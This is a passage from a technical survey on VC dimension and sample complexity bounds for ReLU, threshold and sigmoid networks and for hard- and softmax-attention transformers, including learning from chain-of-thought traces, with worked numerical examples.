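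Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov had already used the layer-by-layer argument in 1998, in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, to get a bound of order WL log W + WL². Their proof allowed the degree of the polynomials to double at every layer. But a ReLU outputs either 0 or its net input, so it does not itself raise the degree, and each layer adds only one. Replacing $2^{i-1}$ with i as the degree at layer i removes the WL² term.

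### Counting units instead of layers

A different count gives a bound in terms of the number of ReLUs. It rests on a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*. Suppose a yes/no rule with W real parameters is a logical combination of s polynomial inequalities of degree at most q. Then its VC dimension is at most

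$$2W\log_2(8eqs).$$

The proof counts sign patterns. If the class shatters $v$ points, the inequalities at those points involve $vs$ polynomials in the parameters, which must have at least $2^v$ sign patterns. By Warren's lemma, they have fewer than $2^v$ unless $v$ is below the stated bound.

To apply the theorem, we order the U ReLUs so that each depends only on earlier ones. Once we know which of the first i − 1 ReLUs are on, a single polynomial inequality determines whether the i-th is on. There are $2^{i-1}$ possible combinations of these earlier ReLUs, so fewer than $2^U$ inequalities determine the states of all the ReLUs. At most $2^U$ more determine the sign of the output. The polynomials have degree at most U + 2, and the theorem's bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of inequalities s, so the bound on the VC dimension is of order WU.

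This improves on the bound of order W² that follows from Goldberg and Jerrum's paper, because a network cannot have more units than parameters. For very narrow networks, in which the average layer has fewer than about log W units, it is also smaller than the layer-by-layer bound of order WL log W. For wide networks the layer-by-layer bound is much smaller.

### Writing labels into the digits of a weight

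For a lower bound we need networks that shatter many more points than they have weights. The sine family did this by storing one label in each binary digit of its parameter and recovering the labels through the sine's oscillation. A single ReLU does not oscillate, but a sequence of layers can extract the digits of a number one after another, a technique called bit extraction.

Consider six points, the pairs (i, j) with i = 1, 2 and j = 1, 2, 3. The network receives i as two inputs, of which the i-th is 1 and the other 0, and it receives j as three inputs in the same way. Suppose we want the labels 1, 0, 1 for i = 1 and the labels 0, 1, 1 for i = 2. We read each row as a binary fraction:

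$$a_1 = 0.101 = \tfrac58, \qquad a_2 = 0.011 = \tfrac38 .$$

The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the weights on the two inputs for i, so the weighted sum in the first layer is $a_1$ or $a_2$, depending on i. The later layers start with c equal to this sum. They repeatedly compute the next digit β, which is 1 if c ≥ ½ and 0 otherwise, and replace c with 2c − β. If c starts at 5/8, the digits are 1, 0 and 1, and c becomes 1/4, then 1/2, then 0.

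The test "c ≥ ½" has a jump, whereas every ReLU network computes a continuous function. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) points out that no such network can therefore extract the digits of all numbers between 0 and 1. But here c is always a multiple of 1/8, so it is never strictly between 3/8 and 1/2, and two ReLUs can make the transition inside that gap:

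$$\beta = \max(0,\, 8c-3) - \max(0,\, 8c-4).$$

It remains to pick the j-th digit. If $z_1, z_2, z_3$ are the inputs that encode j, the output is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{3}\max(0,\ \beta_l + z_l - 1),$$

where a term is 1 if both $\beta_l$ and $z_l$ are 1, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting ½ turns the result into a sign. To produce any of the 64 possible labellings of the six points, we only have to change $a_1$ and $a_2$. All other weights stay as they are.

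With n stored weights of p digits each, the same design shatters np points. Each extra digit adds a fixed number of layers and weights and provides n more labels. Bartlett and colleagues' construction reads one digit at a time and uses n + 32p + 2 parameters, 13p + 2 units and 5p + 3 layers. For n = 1,000 and p = 10, a network with 1,322 parameters shatters 10,000 points. As long as p is at most n, the number of parameters W is of order n and the number of units U is of order p. The dimension is then of order WU, so the upper bound from counting units is tight.

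The slope of the transition doubles with every additional digit, which seems to be the construction's weak point. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) avoids this by writing the labels as digits of a number in base 3, using only the digits 0 and 1. The number is below 1/6 if the leading digit is 0 and at least 1/3 if it is 1. This gap is the same however many digits follow, so a transition of slope 6 always suffices. The stored weight still needs p digits of precision.

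Real-valued units are essential here, because a threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1 and could not pass the remaining digits to the next layer. Networks of only linear units have a VC dimension of at most W, and networks of only threshold units have one of order W log W. But Koiran and Sontag showed in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* that a network combining the two, with 19n − 13 parameters, shatters n² points. For n = 100, that is 1,887 parameters and 10,000 points. This settled an open question by showing that the W² in Goldberg and Jerrum's bound was not just an artefact of the proof.

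The number of layers in Koiran and Sontag's network grows in proportion to W. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov made the dependence on depth explicit by showing that, for any L and any W ≥ 10L − 14, some network has a VC dimension of at least ⌊L/2⌋⌊W/2⌋. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the VC dimension reaches the order of W² only when the width is fixed and the depth grows. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) builds such a network with 11 units per layer and 15n + 2 layers, and it shatters on the order of n² points on a line.

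Bartlett and colleagues obtained the remaining logarithmic factor by extracting r binary digits at a time. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^r$ equal parts and use $2^r$ small parallel subnetworks to compute, for each part, an indicator of whether it contains c. For r = 2, the parts correspond to the digit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the first digit is the sum of the last two indicators and the second digit is the sum of the second and fourth. This block has five layers for any r, but it needs roughly $(11 + r)2^r$ parameters.

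The best choice of r is about half of log₂(W/L). Each block then costs on the order of √(W/L) parameters, up to a logarithm, so all the blocks together use only a small part of the budget. About W parameters remain for storage, each with on the order of L log(W/L) readable digits. The result is a network with VC dimension of order

$$WL\log(W/L),$$

for W sufficiently larger than L and L above some constant. If L is at most $W^{0.99}$, then log(W/L) is at least a hundredth of log W, and the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. They also agree, at the order of W², when L is proportional to W.

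These lower bounds hold for specially designed networks. They rule out a better upper bound that depends only on W and L, but another architecture with the same W and L may have a much smaller dimension.

### Where bit extraction stops

Could a cleverer network read more digits from each weight? As c runs through all numbers with p binary digits in increasing order, its last digit alternates between 0 and 1 and so changes $2^p - 1$ times. A network that reads this digit must have an output with at least about that many linear pieces as a function of c. But a piecewise linear network can have only a limited number of pieces. Each layer multiplies the number by a factor at most proportional to its number of connections, and the product over all layers is largest when they share the connections equally. For ReLUs this leads to

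$$p \le L\log_2(26\,W/L).$$

In a network with W weights and L layers, at most W weights can store digits, so no version of bit extraction can shatter more than on the order of WL log(W/L) points. For a network with three layers and about 89,000 parameters, the inequality allows up to 58 digits per weight.

Bartlett and colleagues also conclude that closing the gap for curved activation functions will require a different technique, but their theorem leaves open whether bit extraction can close it. With quadratic pieces, the theorem's limit on p rises to the order of L² + L log(W/L), which would be enough to match the known upper bound.

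### Other activation functions

The region-counting argument works for any activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces. The table gives the orders of the best bounds for a fixed number of pieces and fixed degree. The lower bounds hold for some networks of each size.

| Activation function | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant (threshold units) | W log W | W log W |
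| Piecewise linear (ReLU), by depth | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise linear (ReLU), by units | WU | WU |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | WL log W + WL², and also WU | WL log(W/L) |

Depth makes no difference for threshold units because their outputs are constant within a region. The net inputs of the next layer therefore depend only on that layer's weights, so each weight counts only once. The upper bound goes back to Thomas Cover's work in the 1960s. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, gave a short proof that applies the Sauer–Shelah lemma to each unit and multiplies the results. It shows that a network with N units, including the output, has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN).

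The VC dimension of a network of threshold units can exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions, which equals its number of parameters and had been a natural guess for the upper limit. *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) proves this with three-layer networks that have at most 17n² connections and a VC dimension of at least n² log₂ n. This lower bound overtakes 17n² only at around n = 2¹⁷, when the network has hundreds of billions of connections, so the result concerns growth rates and provides little information about networks of moderate size.

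With quadratic pieces, the degree of the polynomials can more than double from one layer to the next. The logarithm of the degree then grows in proportion to depth, and summing over the layers gives the term WL². Nobody knows whether this term is necessary. If the activation function is instead a single polynomial of degree at least 2, without breakpoints, Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* shows that the dimension can reach order WL but cannot exceed it. Sakurai also stated a lower bound of order WL log(U/L) for piecewise polynomials about twenty years before Bartlett and colleagues' journal paper, but published only an outline of the proof.

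For networks with one hidden layer, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) collects upper and lower bounds of order W log W for both piecewise linear and piecewise polynomial units. The contrast between the rows of the table is thus entirely due to depth. This contrast carries over to approximation, where Achour and colleagues use these upper bounds to derive separate limits for the three kinds of activation function.

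The orders in the table seem unchanged since 2019. *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) still cites the 2019 bounds as nearly tight. For powers of the ReLU, such as max(0, z)², *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) relies on the older upper bounds of order W² and L²W log W.

### A network with 88,701 parameters

Consider a network that takes the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, has two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, and returns one number. Its layers have 78,500, 10,100 and 101 parameters, so W = 88,701. The first-layer parameters count three times, the second-layer ones twice and the last ones once:

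$$S = 3\times 78{,}500 + 2\times 10{,}100 + 101 = 255{,}801, \qquad R = 100 + 2\times 100 + 3 = 303 .$$

The effective depth is 2.88 and the logarithm in the bound is about 15.1, so the VC dimension is at most about 3.86 million. For the pseudo-dimension we add one weight in the last layer, which raises the bound by about 15.

We can compare this with a lower bound for the same architecture, using a slicing construction that Baum and Haussler describe for threshold units. Take 78,400 points in general position, so that a hyperplane through any 784 of them contains none of the others. Given any labels, consider the rarer one, which at most 39,200 points have, and divide these points into 50 groups of at most 784. For each group, choose a hyperplane t(x) = 0 that contains the group and no other point of the set. Two first-layer ReLUs compute max(0, t) and max(0, −t), which add up to |t|. A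 second-layer ReLU then computes

$$\max(0,\ 1 - c\,|t|),$$

which is 1 on the group and, for large enough c, 0 at all the other points. The 50 groups use all 100 units of the first layer and half of the second, and the output unit adds up the results. The network therefore shatters the 78,400 points.

| Method | Bound for 784-100-100-1 |
|---|---|
| Slicing (lower bound) | 78,400 |
| Region counting with effective depth | 3.9 million |
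| Region counting as in 1998 | 16.6 million |
| Counting units | 38 million |
| Threshold units in place of ReLUs | 1.6 million |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 1.4 million |

The last row needs none of the theory in this section. A 16-bit number has at most $2^{16}$ values, so 88,701 of them allow at most

$$2^{16W} = 2^{1{,}419{,}216}$$

settings of the weights, and the network can compute no more functions than that. As with the sine family stored in 64 bits, the class can shatter no more points than there are bits, so both the VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension are at most 16W, or about 1.4 million. The count remains valid if the computer also rounds the results of intermediate steps, because the stored weights still determine the function.

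Goldberg and Jerrum made the same observation for weights with any fixed number of digits, but considered it unenlightening. It depends on how a computer represents numbers and ignores everything else about the class. But for this network it gives a bound almost three times smaller than the region-counting theorem does. With 32-bit weights the bound is 2.8 million, still below the theorem's 3.86 million. The theorem gives the smaller bound only if each weight has 44 bits or more, because 3.86 million is 43.6 labels per weight.

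The gap widens as networks get deeper. For a million parameters in 100 layers, WL log₂ W is about 2 billion, while 16-bit weights limit the dimension to 16 million at any depth. A general result by Goldberg and Jerrum explains the extra factor. They show that a rule with W real parameters and a running time of t arithmetic steps has a VC dimension at most of order Wt, and interpret this as a limit on how much information a computation can extract from a real number in a given time. Each layer of a network is another step in which more digits of the weights can be extracted, but no number of layers can extract more than 16 bits from a 16-bit weight.

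The depth factor in the bounds for ReLU networks therefore depends on unlimited numerical precision. A network can reach a dimension of order WL log(W/L) only if its weights hold on the order of L log(W/L) bits each on average. The W log W bound for threshold units requires much less precision. Maass's networks use whole numbers between 1 and n for the weights that store the labels, so log₂ n bits per weight are enough, and a constant fraction of the network's bits stores labels.

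## Transformers with hard attention

Yang and colleagues proved that the number of training examples a hard-attention transformer needs depends on the input length T, though only logarithmically, even though the transformer uses the same weights at every position. The VC dimension of such a transformer with W parameters and L layers is at most of order LW log(TW), and for some architectures it is at least of order LW log(TW/L). The proofs adapt region counting and storing labels in the digits of a weight, the two techniques that gave the ReLU bounds.

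### The model

Each layer consists of attention, with any number of heads, followed by a feedforward part. Position i can use only positions j ≤ i. If $S_i$ is the set of those positions with the highest score $\langle Q_i, K_j\rangle$, the head's output at position i is

$$\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i} V_j .$$

Usually $S_i$ has one member, and the head copies that position's value. The results also hold if ties go to the leftmost or rightmost position instead of being averaged. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, and a small ReLU network of bounded depth then processes each position separately. Skip connections, which add a step's input to its output, are optional. The transformer outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of the entries of the last position's final vector is positive.

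The weights can be any real numbers, and the arithmetic is exact. The positional encoding, a vector added to each input to mark its position, can be arbitrary but must be fixed in advance, and it does not count towards W. A trainable encoding with a separate vector for each position would make W grow with T. The model omits layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector by its standard deviation and would add division and square roots to the formulas.

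### Comparing scores

In a ReLU network, the output is a polynomial in the weights once we know which units are on. With hard attention, we also have to know the set $S_i$ of positions with the highest score. Once $S_i$ is known, the factor $1/|S_i|$ is a constant and the head's output is the average of the values at those positions. If the vectors entering the layer are polynomials in the weights, then so are the values and the head's output.

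The scores are products of queries and keys, so their degree is about twice that of the vectors they come from. But they only determine which positions attention selects, and their size does not otherwise affect the output. The degree of the vectors therefore grows by a constant per layer, as in a ReLU network. In softmax attention, by contrast, the exponentials of the scores enter the output.

To find the highest scores, it is enough to know the sign of every difference

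$$\langle Q_i, K_p\rangle - \langle Q_i, K_q\rangle, \qquad p < q \le i,$$

where a difference of zero means a tie. Position i can see i positions, which form i(i − 1)/2 pairs. Summing over all positions gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{i}{2} = \binom{T+1}{3} \approx \frac{T^3}{6}$$

differences for each head and each input sequence. For T = 9 there are 120, and for T = 1,000 about 167 million.

Suppose the class shatters m input sequences. A layer has at most about W heads and W ReLUs, so we have to cut the space of weights along at most about $mWT^3$ score differences and $mWT$ net inputs of ReLUs. Warren's lemma divides the number of polynomials by the number of variables, which cancels the factor W, so the logarithm of the number of new regions per layer is at most of order

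$$W\log(mT^3L).$$

Adding these logarithms over the layers and requiring $2^m$ patterns gives

$$m \le C\,WL\,(\log m + \log T + \log L)$$

for some constant C. Solving for m gives the upper bound of order LW log(TW), provided L is at most W.

The cube of T thus contributes only a factor of 3 in front of log T. Goldberg and Jerrum's general bound, which is of order W times the running time, would be much worse here because the running time grows at least linearly in T. Region counting gives a smaller bound because all the comparisons in a layer happen in parallel, so Warren's lemma is applied only once per layer.

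### Looking up an address

For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues design inputs that contain a list of all possible label patterns. A weight stores the position of the right pattern, and attention retrieves it.

Take T = 9. The last position holds the query, and the other eight, numbered 0 to 7, have room for all eight patterns of three bits. Position t corresponds to the binary digits of t, starting with the lowest:

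| Position t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we want the labels 1, 0, 1 for three input sequences. This pattern is at position 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, so we store the address 5 in a weight. The first sequence contains the first row of bits, the second contains the second row, and the third contains the third row. In each sequence, the vector at position t also contains t and −t².

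From an address r, the attention head at the last position computes the scores

$$2rt - t^2 = r^2 - (t-r)^2,$$

which are highest at the integer t nearest to r. For r = 5, positions 4, 5 and 6 have scores of 24, 25 and 24. The head therefore returns the bit at position 5, which is 1 in the first sequence, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. To produce any other labels for these sequences, we only have to change the address.

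A single weight can hold one address for each layer. Suppose that a second layer should use address 3, which stands for the labels 1, 1, 0. We then store

$$5 + \tfrac{3}{18} \approx 5.167 .$$

The nearest integer is still 5, so the first layer retrieves position 5. Its feedforward part subtracts 5 and multiplies by 18, which leaves 3 for the second layer. With L layers, the weight encodes L addresses as digits in base 2T = 18. The later digits add at most 7/17, which is less than ½, to the current address, so the nearest integer is always that address. Each input sequence also specifies a layer, and the network outputs the bit it retrieves in that layer.

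If there are n such weights, the last position's vector specifies which one to use. The network then shatters 3nL sequences for T = 9, and $nL\lfloor\log_2(T-1)\rfloor$ in general. The rest of the network needs only a constant number of parameters per layer. If W is at least some constant times L, n can therefore be a fixed fraction of W, which makes the VC dimension at least of order WL log T.

This construction is bit extraction with larger digits. The ReLU networks of Bartlett and colleagues needed about $2^r$ parallel subnetworks to read $r$ binary digits in one step. Here the input contains the table of patterns, so reading more digits per step requires a longer input but no more parameters.

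The remaining part of the lower bound comes from the feedforward parts. If the last position attends only to itself, the transformer is an ordinary ReLU network, and some architectures of this kind have VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). The larger of the two lower bounds is at least half their sum, which is of order

$$WL\,\big(\log T + \log(W/L)\big) = WL\log(TW/L).$$

Benjamin Edelman and colleagues showed in 2022 that the VC dimension grows at least as fast as log T even when the number of parameters is fixed. It was still possible that length only added a log T term to a bound based on the network's size. The retrieval construction rules this out because log T multiplies WL in its lower bound.

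### How much length matters

For W = 10⁶, increasing T from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises log₂(TW) from about 30 to 40, so the bound grows by a third for inputs a thousand times as long. The explicit bound in the proof grows a little more because log T has a somewhat larger coefficient than log W, but it still grows far less than T. Bounds that use the size of the weights instead of their number can be independent of T.

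The retrieval construction also relies on very precise weights. A weight that holds L addresses in base 2T needs about L log₂(2T) bits, or roughly 350 bits for 32 layers and T = 1,000. With 16-bit weights, the VC dimension is at most 16W, whatever the length and depth. The expression LW log₂(TW) exceeds 16W even for a single layer when W = 10⁶ and T = 1,000. The lower bound therefore depends on unlimited precision and does not show that a transformer in 16-bit arithmetic needs more examples for longer inputs.

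### Learning from chains of thought

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. A chain of thought is a series of these tokens that leads to an answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the learning problem that Yang and colleagues apply to transformers. Prompts of T tokens come from an unknown distribution, and an unknown transformer in the class continues each prompt by T′ tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner receives m prompts with their full traces (all T′ tokens) and must predict the answers to new prompts. Mistakes in the intermediate tokens do not count as errors.

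Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each token of a trace from the correct earlier tokens instead of from the model's own output. Here it means choosing any transformer in the class that predicts every token of every training trace correctly.

Since the training data contain more than the answers, the VC dimension of the prompt-to-answer functions no longer determines the sample size. Yang and colleagues use two other dimensions:

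- A class trace-shatters a set of prompts if we can assign each prompt a reference trace so that, for every yes/no pattern, some function in the class reproduces the reference trace exactly on the "yes" prompts and departs from it somewhere on the "no" prompts. The trace-shattering dimension $d_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the size of the largest such set.
- A class answer-shatters a set of prompts if we can assign each prompt a fixed sequence of T′ − 1 tokens so that, for every pattern of zeros and ones, some function in the class generates these sequences and then gives the answers in the pattern. The answer-shattering dimension $d_{\mathrm{ans}}$ is the size of the largest such set.

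An answer-shattered set is also trace-shattered, because we can take the fixed sequence followed by a 1 as the reference trace. So $d_{\mathrm{ans}} \le d_{\mathrm{tr}}$.

Teacher forcing has an error of at most ε on the answers, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d_{\mathrm{tr}}\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof treats "reproduces the whole trace" as a yes/no property with VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{tr}}$. Whenever a function reproduces the whole trace, it also gets the answer right, so its error on answers is at most its error on traces. The bound contains 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because some function in the class makes no errors, and a function that errs on more than a fraction ε of traces is unlikely to fit all m examples.

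Conversely, every learning rule needs at least a constant times $d_{\mathrm{ans}}/\varepsilon$ examples. The proof uses a distribution that gives one prompt of an answer-shattered set probability 1 − 4ε and divides the remaining 4ε equally among the others. With fewer than $d_{\mathrm{ans}}/(32\varepsilon)$ examples, each rare prompt is absent from the sample with probability at least ¾. The traces of other prompts contain no information about an absent prompt's answer, so the learner can only guess. For some choice of answers, the error is then at least ε with probability at least 1/6.

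### Both dimensions for transformers

A transformer reproduces a trace exactly if and only if it predicts each token correctly from the correct tokens before it. Whether it reproduces n traces therefore depends on nT′ next-token predictions, each from at most T + T′ tokens. Region counting for nT′ inputs instead of n only adds log T′ to the logarithm, which gives

$$d_{\mathrm{tr}} = O\big(WL\log((T+T')W)\big)$$

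if the number of different tokens is at most polynomial in W. The general theorem of Joshi and colleagues would instead multiply the one-step VC dimension by log T′, which is about 10 for a thousand generated tokens.

For the lower bound, the trace now serves as the list of patterns. Suppose there are three prompts. The transformer first generates tokens that encode which prompt it received, and then all eight 3-bit patterns in a fixed order. The address 5 is again stored in a weight, but a gate keeps it from having any effect until the last step, when attention retrieves the bit of pattern 5 for that prompt as the answer. The trace has 44 tokens, and the first 43 don't depend on the labels we want, so a learner that sees them gains no information about the address.

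Storing many addresses in W weights and reading them in L layers, as before, gives an answer-shattering dimension of order WL log(T + T′) for some architectures. Together with the lower bound for ReLU networks, this means that in the worst case every learning rule needs on the order of

$$\frac{WL\log\big((T+T')W/L\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples.

This last bound requires T′ to be at least of order WL log(W/L), which is about 170 million tokens for W = 10⁶ and L = 10 if the constant is 1. For shorter traces, the construction with the list still gives WL log(T + T′). With W = 10⁶ and a total length of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is about 10 in this bound and 30 in the upper bound, so the two bounds differ by a factor of three in addition to their unknown constants.

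### In what sense teacher forcing is optimal

In the worst case over transformer architectures, no rule that learns from full traces can improve on the number of examples teacher forcing needs by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The result assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces every trace exactly, and that the learner can find weights that fit all the traces it sees. It does not limit the computation needed to find them.

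Each assumption matters in practice. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training with teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate predictor on simple planning tasks. It also cites a result that, when no model in the class fits the data exactly, the error of next-token prediction relative to the best model must grow with sequence length for a broad family of training objectives.

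If the learner sees only the answers, the sample size can depend much more strongly on T′. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives an example with binary tokens. Each function in the class corresponds to an infinite binary sequence. The function outputs the next bit of its sequence if the text so far is the beginning of that sequence, and 0 otherwise. The one-step VC dimension is 1. However, if a sequence begins with T′ zeros, the answers after T′ steps to the prompts 0, 00, 000 and so on, up to T′ zeros, are the next T′ bits of the sequence, one bit per prompt. These bits can be anything, so the VC dimension of the prompt-to-answer functions is T′. With full traces, a single example for the longest prompt reveals all these bits.

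For a class of finite VC dimension, growth in T′ is at most linear, and Hanneke and colleagues show that essentially every rate between constant and linear occurs for some class. One question Yang and colleagues leave open is the rate for transformers trained only on answers.

They also ask whether teacher forcing is optimal for classes other than transformers. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) gives a partial answer under a stricter criterion, which counts a prediction as wrong if any token of the trace is wrong. For binary tokens and a one-step class of VC dimension v, Li proved that the best learner needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε full traces, whatever their length. But for some classes, choosing at random among the functions that fit the training traces can require log T′ times as many. Because the criterion is stricter, this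 does not settle how well teacher forcing predicts the answers alone.

Li's result is consistent with the dependence on T′ for transformers. A transformer has to process long inputs to generate long traces, and its one-step VC dimension already grows with log(T + T′).

Li's learner is impractical because it has to compare all the traces that the class could generate on the training prompts and the new prompt. Altabaa and colleagues achieve the same rate for binary tokens by using teacher forcing to train several models on random resamples of the data, then choosing each token by majority vote. The vote only needs most models to be right at each step, so no single model has to be right at every step. The method uses about log₂(2T′/δ) models, or 16 when T′ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. For transformers with binary tokens, it also removes the log(1/ε) factor from the sample size for teacher forcing.

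### Gated units and real-valued outputs

Some transformers use gated units, which multiply one number by the ReLU of another. The degree of the polynomials can then double at each layer, as it can with quadratic activation functions in feedforward networks. This adds a factor of L to the upper bound, which becomes WL² log T, up to further logarithmic factors in W and L.

The upper and lower bounds for ReLU transformers carry over to the pseudo-dimension if the output is a real number, such as the weighted sum at the last position before taking its sign. As in feedforward networks, using a separate threshold for each input does not change the region count, so the pseudo-dimension d is also at most of order LW log(TW). For softmax attention, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the VC dimension of order T⁴ for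 a fixed architecture.

By the chaining bound, regression with outputs in [0, B] thus needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(LW\log(TW)+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples to keep every generalisation gap below ε. An example here is a whole sequence with its target. A sequence of 1,000 tokens counts once, because its tokens are not independent draws.

The dependence on T remains even if we accept a coarser error. Before taking the sign, the retrieval network computes exactly 0 or 1, so each output is ½ away from a threshold of ½. Its fat-shattering dimension at γ = ½ is therefore also at least of order WL log T, even if we clip all outputs to [0,1]. Reducing this dimension requires limits on the weights.

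## Transformers with softmax attention

With hard attention, a transformer's output is a polynomial in its weights once we know which positions have the highest scores. Softmax gives every position a share in the output, equal to a ratio of exponentials of scores. This ratio doesn't become a polynomial however finely we divide the space of weights, so we can't use Warren's lemma, which needs polynomials of a known degree. The best known upper bounds use a theorem about exponentials instead. For a fixed architecture, they grow like T⁴, compared with log T for hard attention.

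If a head sees only two positions, with scores a and b, the first position gets the weight

$$\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}},$$

which is the standard sigmoid of a − b. Sigmoid networks thus pose the same difficulty in a simpler form, and the tools for softmax transformers come from work on them.

### Counting the zeros of exponentials

A polynomial has no more roots than its degree, and sums of exponentials obey a similar rule, with the number of terms in place of the degree. Consider

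$$f(x) = c_1 e^{\lambda_1 x} + \dots + c_n e^{\lambda_n x}$$

with different exponents and non-zero coefficients. Dividing by $e^{\lambda_1 x}$ leaves the zeros where they are and turns the first term into a constant. Differentiating then removes the constant, which leaves n − 1 exponentials. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so each round of dividing and differentiating loses at most one zero. After n − 1 rounds only a single exponential is left, and it is never zero. So f has at most n − 1 zeros.

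For example, $e^{3x} - 3e^{2x} + 2e^{x}$ is zero only at x = 0 and x = ln 2. Multiplying all the exponents by 100 moves the zeros closer together but doesn't add any.

The mathematician Askold Khovanskii extended this kind of count to systems of equations. Take n equations in n unknowns, each a polynomial of degree at most D in the unknowns and in q exponentials of linear expressions. If the solutions are isolated points at which the equations are independent, there are at most

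$$2^{q(q-1)/2}\, D^n\, (nD+1)^q$$

of them. With fewer equations than unknowns, the solutions form curves or surfaces, and a longer formula bounds the number of connected components, meaning separate pieces. Its logarithm is of order q² + M log M, where M is the largest of the number of equations, the number of unknowns and the degree.

The q² in the exponent makes the bound very loose in one variable. The same repeated differentiation shows that an equation in which a constant, a multiple of x and q exponentials sum to zero has at most q + 1 solutions, while Khovanskii's formula gives a bound of $2^{q(q+1)/2}$. For ten exponentials, Khovanskii's bound is about 4 × 10¹⁶, but there are at most 11 solutions.

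### Sigmoid networks

Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre turned such counts into bounds on the VC dimension in 1997. Their theorem concerns yes/no rules with W real parameters that are logical combinations of inequalities, each comparing one of s smooth functions with zero. Fix some inputs, pick at most W of the resulting functions of the parameters, and set each equal to a constant. If the solutions have at most B connected components whenever they form a smooth set of the expected dimension, then

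$$\mathrm{VC} \le 2\log_2 B + (16 + 2\log_2 s)\,W .$$

As in region counting, the surfaces where the functions are zero divide the parameter space into regions. The number of connected components in the intersections of these surfaces bounds the number of regions. We need to consider only up to W functions at a time because more than W surfaces in a W-dimensional space usually have no point in common.

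In a sigmoid network with several layers, exponentials appear inside other exponentials, which Khovanskii's theorem does not allow. Karpinski and Macintyre get round this by adding unknowns. For each unit, z stands for the net input and y for the output, with the equations

$$z = \text{weighted sum of earlier outputs}, \qquad y\,(1+e^{-z}) = 1 .$$

Every exponential now has a single unknown in its exponent. Each input requires U exponentials, one per unit, and the W functions may come from W different inputs. So q can be as large as WU, and the bound on the VC dimension is of order (WU)². In the earlier example of 41 parameters and nine sigmoid units, the (WU)² term contributes 369² = 136,161 of the total of about 200,600.

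For a lower bound, we can adapt Koiran and Sontag's network, which combines linear and threshold units and has a VC dimension of order W². A sigmoid with very large weights behaves like a threshold unit, and a sigmoid whose inputs stay close to zero is almost linear. Shattering involves only finitely many points and patterns, so a sigmoid network that approximates the original closely enough shatters the same points, and its VC dimension is also at least of order W². The number of units in these networks is proportional to W, so the upper bound for them is of order W⁴. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* that it remains open whether the upper bounds for such exponential classes are optimal, and they cite a conjecture that the bounds can be improved.

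### A bound from counting operations

Anthony and Bartlett's Theorem 8.14 spares us from setting up the equations for each new architecture. It covers any yes/no rule with W parameters that a program can compute in at most t steps, where a step is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, an exponential, a comparison that decides what the program does next, or the output of the answer. If at most q of the steps are exponentials, then

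$$\mathrm{VC} \le \big(W(q+1)\big)^2 + 11\,W(q+1)\big(t + \log_2(9W(q+1))\big).$$

A ReLU costs only a comparison, so a transformer with ReLUs needs exponentials only for softmax. Each of its H heads in each of L layers computes one exponential for every pair of positions. Jiao and colleagues therefore take q to be of order LHT² and apply the theorem. They treat T as a constant, but we can read off the dependence on T from the leading term, which is of order

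$$W^2 L^2 H^2 T^4 .$$

The pseudo-dimension has a bound of the same order.

If W = 10⁶, L = 10, H = 8 and T = 1,000, and each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, then each head computes 500,500 exponentials per layer, or about 40 million across all heads and layers. The leading term is then 1.6 × 10²⁷, while LW log₂(TW) from the hard-attention bound is about 3 × 10⁸. The limit of 16W for 16-bit weights, here 16 million, also applies to softmax attention.

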